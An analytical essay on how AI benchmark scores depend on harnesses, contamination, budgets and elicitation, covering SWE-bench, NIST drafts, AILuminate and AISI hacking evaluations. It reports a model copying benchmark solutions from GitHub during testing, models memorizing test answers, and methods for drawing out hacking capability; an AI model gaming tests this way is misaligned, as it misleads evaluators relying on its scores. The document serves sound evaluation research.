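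Some of these differences matter much less than others. OpenAI left out 23 tasks because their solutions wouldn't run on its computers, and reported that GPT-4.1 solved 54.6% of the remaining 477. GPT-4.1's score on all 500 would have been 52.1% if it had failed all 23 and 56.7% if it had solved them, so leaving them out changed the score by at most 2.5 percentage points. Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks and calculates that doing so would move GPT-5 Mini's score on another leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%.

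The number of trials also matters little if the company averages them. Averaging 25 trials instead of 4 reduces random error but doesn't push the score up or down. Picking the best of several attempts raises the score. Anthropic reported 72.5% for Claude Opus 4 and 72.7% for Claude Sonnet 4 under its ordinary method. The scores rose to 79.4% and 80.2% when it let each model make several attempts at a task, threw out any that broke the tests the model could see, and had another model choose among the rest.

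### How far the harness moves a score

The harness can matter more than any of this. OpenAI noted in its 2024 announcement that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of the original benchmark, ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the harness. For more recent models on SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found differences of up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134 public submissions to the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. Among models that appeared with at least two harnesses, the median gap between a model's best and worst harness was 15.6 percentage points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores ranged from 33.6% to 63.4% across nine harnesses. The top thirty submissions spanned only 8.8 points, so a different harness could easily move a model from one end of that group to the other.

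These weren't controlled experiments. Different teams submitted the results at different times, and some probably worked harder than others. Even when the same team submitted the same model and harness more than once, the scores typically differed by about 5 points.

Liu and colleagues also found that the best harness depends on the model. Agentless and a harness from the company EPAM swapped places when the model changed from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-4o, so subtracting a fixed number of points for each harness can't make the scores comparable.

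There were several common procedures for running the benchmark. The leaderboard on SWE-bench's own site runs every model in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness with only a command line. Epoch AI built a different harness. When it upgraded that harness and raised its token limits in February 2026, scores improved significantly, so it retested the main models and removed the older results from its default graph. A country that moves to a higher-tier method recalculates its past emissions for the same reason.

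SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark's successor, is also run in different ways. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* uses a harness called Terminus-2 for every model, while the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* combines results from two other harnesses and gives some models 50 turns and others 250.

### How the default expired

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for dropping the benchmark. The first is that many tests reject correct solutions. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't reliably solve in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. One task's tests required a specific function name that the instructions never mentioned.

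The 59.4% error rate applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, all of which were hard for o3. That is about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. This share is still well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5–10%, even though each task had already passed a review by three developers.

The second reason is contamination, the leak of test questions or answers into training data. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the instructions for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible from the instructions alone.

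Scores kept rising afterwards. *SWE-bench Verified*, from the model-testing company Vals AI, listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% in September 2026. If that score covers all 500 tasks, the model solved 485. About 418 tasks were free of the flaws OpenAI found, so it must have solved at least about 67 flawed ones, unless someone had repaired them. It may have memorized some of the answers, or inferred the unstated requirements from the surrounding code.

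Liu and colleagues looked for signs of contamination in a different way and found none. The ten best submissions were no better at older tasks, which have had more time to spread online. I think this is weak evidence against contamination, because the original benchmark came out in 2023 and even the newest tasks have been public for years.

The benchmark had also stopped separating the best systems. The top ten submissions all solved the same 285 tasks and all failed the same 51, so their results differed only on the other 164. Liu and colleagues compared each of the top thirty with the next one down and found no statistically significant difference in any of the 29 pairs. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models.

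OpenAI instead recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks. The best score on those tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of them were broken too. In one task, the instructions specified a single space at the start of a line, but the hidden test required two. According to the coding company Verdent, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on July 8, less than five months after making it.

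Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, which took 23 engineers 404 hours. They also cut off internet access during the test, because one leading model had copied solutions from GitHub. The model had solved 351 tasks that way, and only 237 of those held up once GitHub was blocked. The difference, 16% of the benchmark, came from one setting in the harness.

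The new, repaired version has 642 tasks, and Claude Opus 5 failed only four of them, so the benchmark had little room to rank the very best models even on the day it came out. The benchmark can still distinguish weaker models, and scores on a harder subset of 51 tasks range from 52.9% to 98.0%.

A fixed protocol of the kind governments are now drafting would have made the scores more comparable, but it wouldn't have kept the benchmark from going out of date. This can happen because developers train on a benchmark's answers or just because models get better, much as an emission factor for cattle goes out of date when farming changes. Any standard that names a default benchmark should therefore specify who reviews the benchmark, how often, and what would make them replace it.

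For safety, the direction of the error also matters. A contaminated benchmark overstates a model's capability, so it might trigger further testing that the model doesn't need. Tests that reject correct answers understate it, which could keep a dangerous model below the threshold for that testing. Saturation is less dangerous, but if every new model scores 97%, every developer has to move to the higher tier and the default benchmark no longer saves any work.

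### Missing settings and conflicting scores

SWE-bench Verified was probably better documented than most benchmarks. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and calculated three figures that are easy to misread.

Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of results lacked information needed to rerun the evaluation. For most benchmarks, they looked for just two settings: the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and the maximum length of an answer. For benchmarks like SWE-bench, where the model uses tools, they also looked for the harness, the evaluation plan and its limits. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 48,698 lacked at least one of these.

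A setting counts as missing if it isn't in the database, though some developers may have published it elsewhere. But the requirement is very lenient. It ignores hardware and random seeds, so a result could include both settings and still be hard to reproduce. Developers did worse than outsiders on 180 pairs of models and benchmarks that both had reported. The developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, compared with 16.6% for the outsiders' entries.

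Reuel and colleagues also found that only one party had reported results for 98.2% of 49,865 model-benchmark pairs. That party was often someone other than the model's developer. The developer was the only source in 15.1% of cases for benchmarks that involve tools, and in 0.8% for safety benchmarks. The 98.2% figure also gives obscure models as much weight as famous ones such as GPT-5, which had results from 19 organisations.

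The third figure is that scores disagreed in 51.9% of groups with several reporters, or 94 of only 181 groups. Reuel and colleagues counted a disagreement when two scores for the same model, benchmark and metric differed by more than 5% of the metric's range, which is five points on a scale from 0 to 100. When they instead counted all of the about 900 model-benchmark pairs with more than one reporter, the share fell to 7.2%, probably because most of those pairs had no two scores on the same metric to compare.

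The 5% threshold also doesn't account for chance, which can easily produce a gap of that size on a small benchmark. And some of the disagreements may come from matching results by name. One organisation reported a score of 20.9% for Llama 3.2 and another reported 61.8%, but Llama 3.2 is a family of models of very different sizes, so they may have tested different ones. The audit is good evidence that scores are published with too little information, but weaker evidence of how often they conflict.

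### Publishing two numbers

The essay that compared the companies' methods proposes that an outside evaluator run a standard harness alongside the company's own and publish both scores. At least a week before a launch, the company would give the evaluator access to the model and choose which benchmarks to run, and the evaluator would commit to publishing the results at launch. Evaluators would ideally be nonprofits with several funders and no company representatives on their boards.

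The essay admits that it would be hard to verify that the tested model is the one the company releases. Companies also have little reason to join while they all benefit from vague numbers, so the essay suggests that governments and other large customers could require outside testing in their contracts.

Epoch AI already does something similar after models come out. Its standard harness includes tools in the style of both Anthropic's and OpenAI's, and it also publishes some results from Claude Code and Codex, the companies' own coding products.

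The case for the second number depends on whether companies train their models to work best with particular tools. If they do, models should score clearly higher in their makers' harnesses. The table shows four comparisons with mini-SWE-agent. The first two come from *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of harness design, and the others from *SWE-Serve* (2026), a benchmark about the software that runs AI models for users.

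| Model | Benchmark | mini-SWE-agent | Company's harness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | SWE-bench Verified | 52.8% | 63.7% | +10.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | SWE-bench Verified | 74.2% | 76.2% | +2.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | SWE-Serve | 75.5% | 73.6% | −1.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | SWE-Serve | 75.5% | 69.8% | −5.7 |

The oldest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, supports the argument well. Anthropic left 11 tasks out of its score, but counting them as failures would only lower it from 63.7% to 62.3%. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports an even larger gain of 14–16 points for Grok 4 when it switched from a public harness to one made by its developer, xAI.

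The newest models don't fit this pattern. SWE-Serve tested them on 53 tasks with three attempts at each, and the neutral harness was ahead by three attempts out of 159 for GPT-5.6 Sol and nine for Claude Opus 5. Those leads are too small to show that the neutral harness is better, but they are evidence against a large advantage for the companies' own harnesses. Newer models may depend less on familiar tools. Dan and colleagues similarly found that, for models with public weights, changing the harness affected the cost of a run more than its accuracy.

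A neutral harness is therefore probably good enough for ranking most recent models on coding tasks. I would still want both numbers for a safety decision, because nobody knows in advance which model will turn out like Grok 4. The developer should act on the higher number. Like the floor on banks' own models, this would stop a company from gaining by using a weak harness.

A model that gets similar scores in two harnesses may still be able to solve tasks it failed in the standard one. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that changing the harness can change which tasks a model solves without raising its overall score, and recommends using several harnesses when the aim is to measure the model itself. For example, if a model solves 75 of 100 tasks in each of two harnesses, but only 65 tasks in both, it has solved 85 different tasks in total.

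## Default procedures for AI evaluations drafted by governments

Companies reporting SWE-bench Verified scores had no common procedure to follow. In January 2026 NIST published a first draft of guidance, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2), that could become the basis for one. It covers how to choose a benchmark, run it, and analyse and report the results. NIST considers automated benchmarks particularly useful for organisations short of time, expertise or resources, which are also the organisations that most need a default.

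The guidance is voluntary and does not seem to have a final version yet. In July the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science released a guide that builds on NIST's draft and gives outside evaluators more specific advice. It was the network's first best-practice document, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

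### What a procedure has to fix

The table lists the main choices that can change a score or what readers can conclude from it. The entries come from the network's guide and, for details of NIST's draft, from Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026) and dcod.ch's Swiss article *Agents IA* (2026).

| Part of the procedure | What the evaluator decides |
|---|---|
| Items | Which questions to use, how many, and how to check whether they have leaked into training data |
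| Prompt format | The wording and layout of the instructions |
| Tools | What software the model can use, and whether it has internet access |
| Effort | How long the model may reason, and its budget |
| Model set-up | Which version and provider to use, and whether safeguards are on |
| Trials | How many attempts per question, and how to combine them |
| Scoring | An answer key, or a marking guide that a person or an AI judge applies |
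| Uncertainty | How to calculate a confidence interval |
| Logs | Which inputs, outputs and settings to keep |

An evaluator can combine the same trials into very different scores, all correct, because each measures something different. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each task on every attempt, and gets five attempts. Its average score is 50%, but it scores about 97% if one success is enough and about 3% if all five attempts must succeed.

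Budgets need similar care. dcod.ch gives the example of limiting an agent to 500,000 weighted tokens of input and output, where tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Such a limit stops a model from beating its rivals just by using more computing power. But a criminal might pay for ten times as much, so a safety test with a tight budget could understate the danger. The network cites British research in which larger budgets raised success rates on hacking tasks.

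The choice of provider also matters, because several companies may run the same open-weight model, and some compress it to save memory or limit how much text it can process at once. The network advises evaluators to compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate any large gap.

For most of these choices, NIST and the network ask evaluators to record and justify what they did but don't set a single value. NIST, for instance, treats the number of trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. Two evaluators could therefore follow the guidance and still get different scores, though readers would be able to see why. These records would supply much of the information that Reuel and colleagues found missing, but they wouldn't make the scores comparable. To do that, a tiered standard would also have to set the values.

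### The same scoring, but not always the same prompts

An evaluator can apply the network's distinction between scoring answers and generating them in four steps:

1. Decide what the result is for, such as choosing a product or assessing a risk.
2. Define the ability to measure, and what the test leaves out.
3. Use the same criteria, marking guide and graders for every model.
4. Decide whether every model should also get the same prompts and settings, or whether to adapt them to each model.

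Suppose two models answer 100 open-ended chemistry questions, and the same AI judge marks all the answers. The figures are invented.

| | Correct with a standard prompt | Correct with a prompt adapted to each model |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 62 | 65 |
| Model B | 48, with 24 refusals | 68 |

A university wants to offer one of the models to its students through a website with fixed instructions. It should test both models with those instructions, and Model A is the better choice. Students would experience Model B's refusals, so the university shouldn't remove them from the test.

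A government agency wants to know whether either of two models, A and B, could help someone make a chemical weapon. It should adapt the prompts, because a determined user would rephrase a question after a refusal, and it should tune them on different questions from those it uses for the final score. With these prompts, the models' scores differ by three questions in 100, which could easily be chance, so the agency would conclude that they are about equally capable. If it had used only the standard prompt, it would have badly underestimated Model B.

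Both organisations need the two models to be scored the same way. If a more lenient judge had marked Model B's answers and raised its score by eight points, neither organisation could tell how much of the gap in scores came from the models.

Even if one judge marks every model, its errors can be unequal. A judge biased towards long answers, for example, will overrate the wordier model. The network therefore recommends checking AI judges against human markers on a representative sample, and suggests using several judges or marking guides. It also lets evaluators refine a marking guide after seeing early answers. To keep the scores comparable, they would then have to re-mark every model's answers with the final guide, which they can do only if they kept the answers.

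The company behind a fixed judge model can also withdraw it. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a US civil rights group, identified this as a significant problem when it tested whether language models steered homebuyers by race. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) explains that the whole test stops working if the judge is withdrawn, and recommends planning for a replacement. One sensible plan would be to have the old and new judges mark the same answers while both are available, much as countries compare two emissions methods over the same years.

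### Accuracy on the test and accuracy on similar questions

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is accuracy on a benchmark's own questions, from "generalized accuracy", which is accuracy on all similar questions.

A model's inconsistency between trials adds uncertainty to both, but the authors' choice of easier or harder questions matters only for generalized accuracy:

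variance for benchmark accuracy = W ÷ (n × k)

variance for generalized accuracy = B ÷ n + W ÷ (n × k)

Here n is the number of questions and k is the number of trials per question. W measures how much the model's results vary, on average, between trials of the same question, and B measures how much its chance of success varies between questions.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions, and a model has a 90% chance of answering half of them correctly and a 50% chance on the rest. Its accuracy is 70%, W is 0.17 and B is 0.04. The 95% intervals are roughly:

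| Trials per question | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±8.1 points | ±9.0 points |
| 10 | ±2.6 points | ±4.7 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | ±3.9 points |

Asking 400 similar questions once each would give an uncertainty of ±4.5 points for generalized accuracy. This is slightly more precise than asking 100 questions ten times each, and requires less than half as many answers. A default procedure should therefore usually add questions before adding trials, if good questions are available.

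The three benchmarks in NIST's study of 22 models were GPQA-Diamond, which has the difficult science questions, BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, and Global-MMLU Lite, which covers several languages. On these results and on simulated data, Keller and colleagues compared ordinary averages with a generalized linear mixed model, a statistical model that estimates the ability of each AI model and the difficulty of each question together. In its simplest form it is:

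log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

where p is the chance of a correct answer. If a model has an ability of 1, it has a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2.

On GPQA-Diamond, the mixed model and the ordinary averages gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy, but the mixed model gave narrower intervals. The most common shortcut, dividing the standard deviation of the question scores by √n, gave valid intervals for generalized accuracy but overly wide ones for benchmark accuracy, so an evaluator using it could miss a real difference between two models on that test.

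The study also found that results can vary in different ways on two sets of questions with the same average score. On BIG-Bench Hard, a group of models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. The models were more consistent across repeated trials of the same table problem, but their success varied more from one table problem to another. Adding questions would therefore be more effective at reducing uncertainty for the table problems, while extra trials would help more with the logic problems.

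The mixed model needs more assumptions than an average, although NIST notes that evaluators can check some of them. Generalized accuracy also has a weakness that no formula can fix, which is that benchmark authors can't draw questions at random from all similar questions, because no complete list of them exists. A narrow interval for "similar questions" can therefore give false confidence about the work people want a model to do.

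### Common hidden tests and custom assessments

NIST started two programmes in the summer of 2026 that suit opposite ends of a tiered standard. The AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) is a voluntary programme of tests on hidden data, with the data, task and scoring all fixed by NIST. The TEVV-Athlon framework helps an organisation design its own assessment.

In NIST's AITE, outside organisations provide unpublished data and a task, and developers submit models. NIST runs the tests in a closed environment, so developers can't train on the questions. It publishes the results of every submitted system and names the organisation that submitted it (NIST, *AITE Overview*, 2026). A developer therefore can't hide a bad score after submitting a model, but one that expects a bad score can choose not to submit.

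The programme is still small, having launched with three tests and results from one model. NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tests but has given no dates. The first tests involve interpreting images of quantum devices, assessing human genetic variants and recognising events in public safety videos. NIST's *AITE Test Results* lists "Example Model 1" with an error of 0.27 on the quantum test and a 95% interval of 0.24 to 0.30. None of the tests measures a dangerous capability, and NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* warns readers not to expect similar performance on new data and tasks. AITE is therefore more useful to AI safety as an example of how to run a common test than as a source of results.

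NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) announced the other programme in August, with a draft numbered NIST AI 200-2. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. An organisation follows four stages to turn its objectives into a set of "events", which are tests that produce data on what it cares about. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts this approach with one-size-fits-all tests. Comments on the draft closed on October 6.

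A hospital may want software to write up doctors' conversations with patients. A common test in the style of AITE could rank ten products on the same hidden recordings. But the hospital's patients may have different accents from the people in those recordings, and its doctors may care most about mistakes in drug doses. The hospital could instead run a custom assessment, using its own recordings and counting errors that would change a patient's treatment. The result would be more relevant to that hospital but much harder to compare with another hospital's.

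A sensible buyer might use the common test to shortlist three products and the custom assessment to choose between them. Corporate Compliance Insights reports that NIST's draft includes a warning about Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people make it a target, which is another reason not to stop after the common test. But both programmes are voluntary, so nothing requires anyone to follow the common test with the custom assessment.

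### AILuminate's grades for chatbots

For safety, the closest thing to a working default is AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. It tests how often a chatbot gives harmful or otherwise unacceptable responses across 12 types of hazard, including violent crime, suicide and indiscriminate weapons. MLCommons' *A collaborative, transparent approach to safer AI* describes 12,000 public prompts for practice and 12,000 private ones for the official test. A group of specially tuned AI models judges the responses.

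The grades mostly depend on a reference system. MLCommons creates it by combining the results of the two open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters that do best on the benchmark (MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*). The table gives MLCommons' cut-offs and applies them to an invented reference system with 240 violating responses out of 12,000, or 2%.

| Grade | Rule | Violating responses out of 12,000 |
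|---|---|---|
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference | More than 720 |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times the reference | 361–720 |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference | 120–360 |
| Very Good | Less than 0.5 times the reference | 12–119 |
| Excellent | Less than 0.1% of responses | Fewer than 12 |

A chatbot could therefore get a "Good" grade while breaking the rules 360 times. The grade is relative to other chatbots, so a buyer who needs to know the risk should look at the rate of violations.

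Relative grades also change when the reference does. If MLCommons adopted a better reference with 120 violations, an unchanged chatbot with 100 would fall from Very Good to Good. Raising the standard as the technology improves makes sense, but anyone comparing grades from different years would need to regrade the old results. "Excellent" avoids this problem because its cut-off is a fixed percentage.

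AILuminate measures how a chatbot responds, not what the underlying model can do. A very capable model with strong safeguards could get an excellent grade, and presumably so could a chatbot that refused every request. The grade would reveal little about the harm someone could do if they got around the safeguards. MLCommons has a draft benchmark that measures how much worse a system behaves when users try to bypass its safeguards.

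Benchmarks can also miss the risks of less obvious requests. The chemistry benchmark DualChem uses ambiguous questions because, according to Scale AI, existing benchmarks focus on explicitly harmful ones. FedScoop reports that models usually answered DualChem's questions even when they recognised a possible harmful use. A chatbot might refuse every request for a weapon and still explain most of the steps when a user asks about them separately. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* advises against relying on that benchmark alone.

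### Objections to NIST's draft

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) objects that NIST concentrates on capability and pays too little attention to reliability. Two AI agents could have the same average score, each completing 70 of 100 tasks, but differ in reliability. If one always fails the same 30, its operator can give those tasks to a person, but if the other fails a different 30 each time, the operator can't know which results to trust.

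The researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs. They ran each task five times and varied the instructions' wording, the data format and the faults in the surrounding software. Agents often handled software faults well but could fail when someone rephrased a request without changing its meaning. Most also couldn't predict which tasks they would get right. Accuracy rose steadily from models released in early 2024 to those released in late 2025, but overall reliability improved only slightly.

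This is good evidence that a default procedure for agents should include repeated trials. But the researchers call their findings preliminary and used only a few benchmarks, and newer models may behave differently. Some of the apparent unreliability came from the tests. When the researchers removed tasks with grading errors from a customer service benchmark, agents' confidence matched their results better.

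Reliability matters less for some safety decisions than for everyday use. A company wouldn't let an agent handle refunds if it succeeded only 20% of the time. But that rate may be enough for an attacker who can try again, because five independent attempts give a 67% chance of at least one success. A standard for dangerous capabilities should therefore report both the average success rate and the chance of at least one success within a realistic number of attempts.

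NFHA and 17 other organisations asked NIST for something much closer to a tiered standard, with stricter evaluation wherever AI affects high-stakes matters such as housing, lending, employment or healthcare. The higher tier could include tests for discrimination, separate results for legally protected groups, human oversight and monitoring after release. It would also combine benchmarks with human review and field tests. In NFHA's housing test, people checking the raw data found invented information and faulty prompts that the automated scoring had missed.

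This proposal sets the tier by how the AI system is used. A lender therefore can't avoid the higher tier by running a weak first test, as it could if the tier depended on a benchmark score. This approach works less well for the developer of a general-purpose model, who may not know how customers will use it. The developer could end up in the top tier for every possible use, or in no tier because each customer is responsible for its own use.

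The Box Commons, a group that wants independent certification of AI agents, complains in its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) that NIST doesn't explain how often to repeat an evaluation or which changes should trigger a new one. An update to a model or its tools could make an old score misleading, even if the original evaluation was excellent.

NIST said it didn't plan to publish the comments, and it doesn't seem to have replied to them publicly. The network's July guide largely excludes tests of agents and refers readers to the Princeton researchers' paper for more on reliability. NIST had always intended to write separate guidance for other kinds of evaluation, such as its November draft on measuring uplift. That guidance may be its answer to some of the critics, but evaluators still have no rule for when a benchmark is enough.

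## Measuring what a particular model can do at its best

A default run can badly understate a dangerous capability. The model may refuse to answer, misread the required format, lack a tool it needs or run out of computing budget partway through a task. Each of these problems lowers its score, and a determined user might get around them all. Evaluators try to fix them before the final test, a process called elicitation. If a model answers 60% of questions correctly under the default procedure and 75% after elicitation, its elicitation gap is 15 points.

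Elicitation is the closest equivalent in AI to measuring a gas plant's emissions with a drone, because evaluators examine one particular model instead of relying on a standard procedure. The errors differ, however. An unbiased drone measurement is as likely to be too high as too low, whereas evaluators see only the abilities they manage to bring out, so a careful elicitation result is usually a lower bound on what the model can do.

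### From a first run to a final score

Suppose an evaluator has 200 hacking tasks and wants to know how many a new model could solve at its best. It would go through roughly five steps:

1. Decide whose use of the model to imitate.
2. Run a few tasks and read the transcripts to see why the model fails.
3. Change the prompts and tools to fix those failures.
4. Raise the computing budget until the score stops rising.
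5. Run the finished set-up once, on tasks kept aside for the purpose.

How hard evaluators should try to draw out a model's capabilities depends on which users they are concerned about. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) explained that evaluators concerned about an inexperienced attacker can take prompts from recorded conversations between such people and a model. For a motivated and well-funded group, AISI would use more specialised elicitation. Prompts from the wrong kind of user would overstate what a novice could do with the model or understate what an expert could do.

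In March 2024, METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI models can work on their own, published guidelines for the next two steps. METR (2024) sorts failures by how easily someone could fix them.

| Failure | Example | What to do about it in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The software cuts off part of the instructions, or the model refuses on ethical grounds | Fix it and rerun the task, or count the task as solved |
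| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Try to fix it on practice tasks, then count any that remain as failures |
| Trade-off | The model checks each step so carefully that it runs out of budget | Treat it as spurious, or handle it like a real failure |

Refusals are spurious failures because a small amount of extra training would probably remove them. Counting a refused task as solved may overstate the model's ability, since it might have failed anyway, but overestimating is safer than underestimating when the aim is to detect danger. METR also warns evaluators not to use their discretion over reruns to lower the total score. If the model often fails even easy tasks, something is probably still wrong with the set-up.

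AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists further techniques. Evaluators can prompt the model to break a task into parts, give it a command line, have it write several answers and pick the best, or set several copies to criticise one another's work. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

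### Keeping the final tasks separate

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls tuning on the final tasks one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests a split into three sets with no tasks in common, which might look like this for the 200 hacking tasks:

| Set | Suggested size | Of 200 tasks | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | 2–5 tasks | 4 | Reading transcripts and trying things by hand |
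| Tuning | 70–80% | 146 | Comparing prompts, tools and settings |
| Final | 20–30% | 50 | One scored run after tuning ends |

Suppose the evaluator skips the split and tries 20 prompts on the 50 final tasks, and the model has a 60% chance of solving any task with any of the prompts. By luck, some prompts will score above 60% and some below. The best of the 20 will score about 73% on average, but the same prompt would average 60% on new tasks. An evaluator that reports the best score will therefore overstate the model's success rate by about 13 points on average.

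The inflation can be worse if the evaluator reads the final tasks while writing the prompt. The evaluator might notice that several tasks hide a password in the same unusual folder and tell the model to look there. The model would then solve those tasks without getting better at hacking anything else. A much higher score on the tuning tasks than on the final ones is a sign of this kind of overfitting.

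The split makes the final score less precise, because fewer tasks are left for it. The network says its percentages are only a rule of thumb and that the number of tasks in each set matters more. With 2,000 tasks, an evaluator could tune on 200 and keep almost all the rest for the final score.

### What larger budgets reveal

The computing budget is usually a limit on tokens, and AISI has studied its effect most closely in hacking. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), AISI gave models up to 50 million tokens per attempt. The security company Irregular ran a parallel test on its own tasks with up to 1,000 turns. Both tests included models from before and during November 2025, and the newer ones made better use of the extra budget. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solvable only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

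Success rose by about the same amount each time the token budget doubled. AISI gives the example of a model that solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If that pattern continued, the next 25 percentage points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens. Measuring the upper limit of a model's ability could therefore become extremely expensive.

But a run of 50 million tokens is still cheap for a leading developer. AISI's average run at that limit cost around $10, and none cost more than $60. AISI later used a hacking benchmark with 71 tasks. At $10 a run, five attempts at each task would cost about $3,550. A power station can claim unreasonable costs when a better meter is too expensive, but a developer could hardly make that claim here.

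The token budget also affects how difficult a task a model seems able to handle. Evaluators often express this as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes with a given reliability. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the best models' horizon for an 80% success rate on hacking tasks was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The longest task in AISI's suite takes a person 12 hours, so the second figure appears to be an extrapolation. Lyptus Research found a similar effect in a separate set of 291 tasks. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens to 10.5 hours with 10 million.

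An evaluation with a tight token budget misses the most worrying results first, because tasks that take people longer also take models more tokens. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete its simulated network attack, The Last Ones. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

AISI nevertheless keeps a limit of 2.5 million tokens for its regular measure of progress in hacking. According to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, it does this so that results stay comparable. In effect, AISI uses a default procedure to track models over time and larger token budgets to find out what they can do. AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the suite's longest tasks within the limit, so even the default procedure has little room left to measure further progress.

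Larger budgets don't help everywhere. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks outside hacking. It used the same harness throughout and gave each model ten attempts at every task. The table compares the usual budget for each benchmark with the enlarged one.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Enlarged budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
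|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath result rests on only 12 problems, and the gain varied a lot between models on both of the top two benchmarks. The two software benchmarks show small gains partly because their usual budgets are already large. When AISI started from 1 million tokens instead, increasing the budget to 10 million raised performance on them by about 25%. A standard could therefore shrink the elicitation gap by setting the default budget near the point where scores level off. AISI is trying to define such "minimum informative budgets".

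McFadyen and colleagues also let models submit up to 999 answers per attempt and counted a task as solved if any answer was right. In half of the attempts, the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. The relevant figure depends on the threat. A hacker can see whether a break-in worked and try again, but someone following a model's instructions for a dangerous chemical may not know which of several answers to trust.

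### When better tools make little difference

Changing the harness may reveal less than raising the budget if the default harness is already good. METR (2026) compared its own general-purpose harnesses with the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI have tuned for their models. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct, a simple loop, and in Claude Code. It ran GPT-5 in Triframe, a more elaborate harness, and in Codex.

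Neither Claude Code nor Codex gave a significantly longer time horizon. When METR repeatedly resampled its results to estimate the role of chance, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget to 32 million barely changed its result. The tasks mostly involved software, which may explain why these results differ from AISI's hacking results.

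The companies' products may have done no better because they are designed for a person to be watching. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering to do more, although no user was there to reply. METR had also paired each model with the one of its two harnesses that seemed to suit it better, so its default already included some elicitation. The experiment is good evidence that a competent default can come close to a specialised product on software tasks, but it doesn't show that a careless default would.

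### Adding a margin for what the test missed

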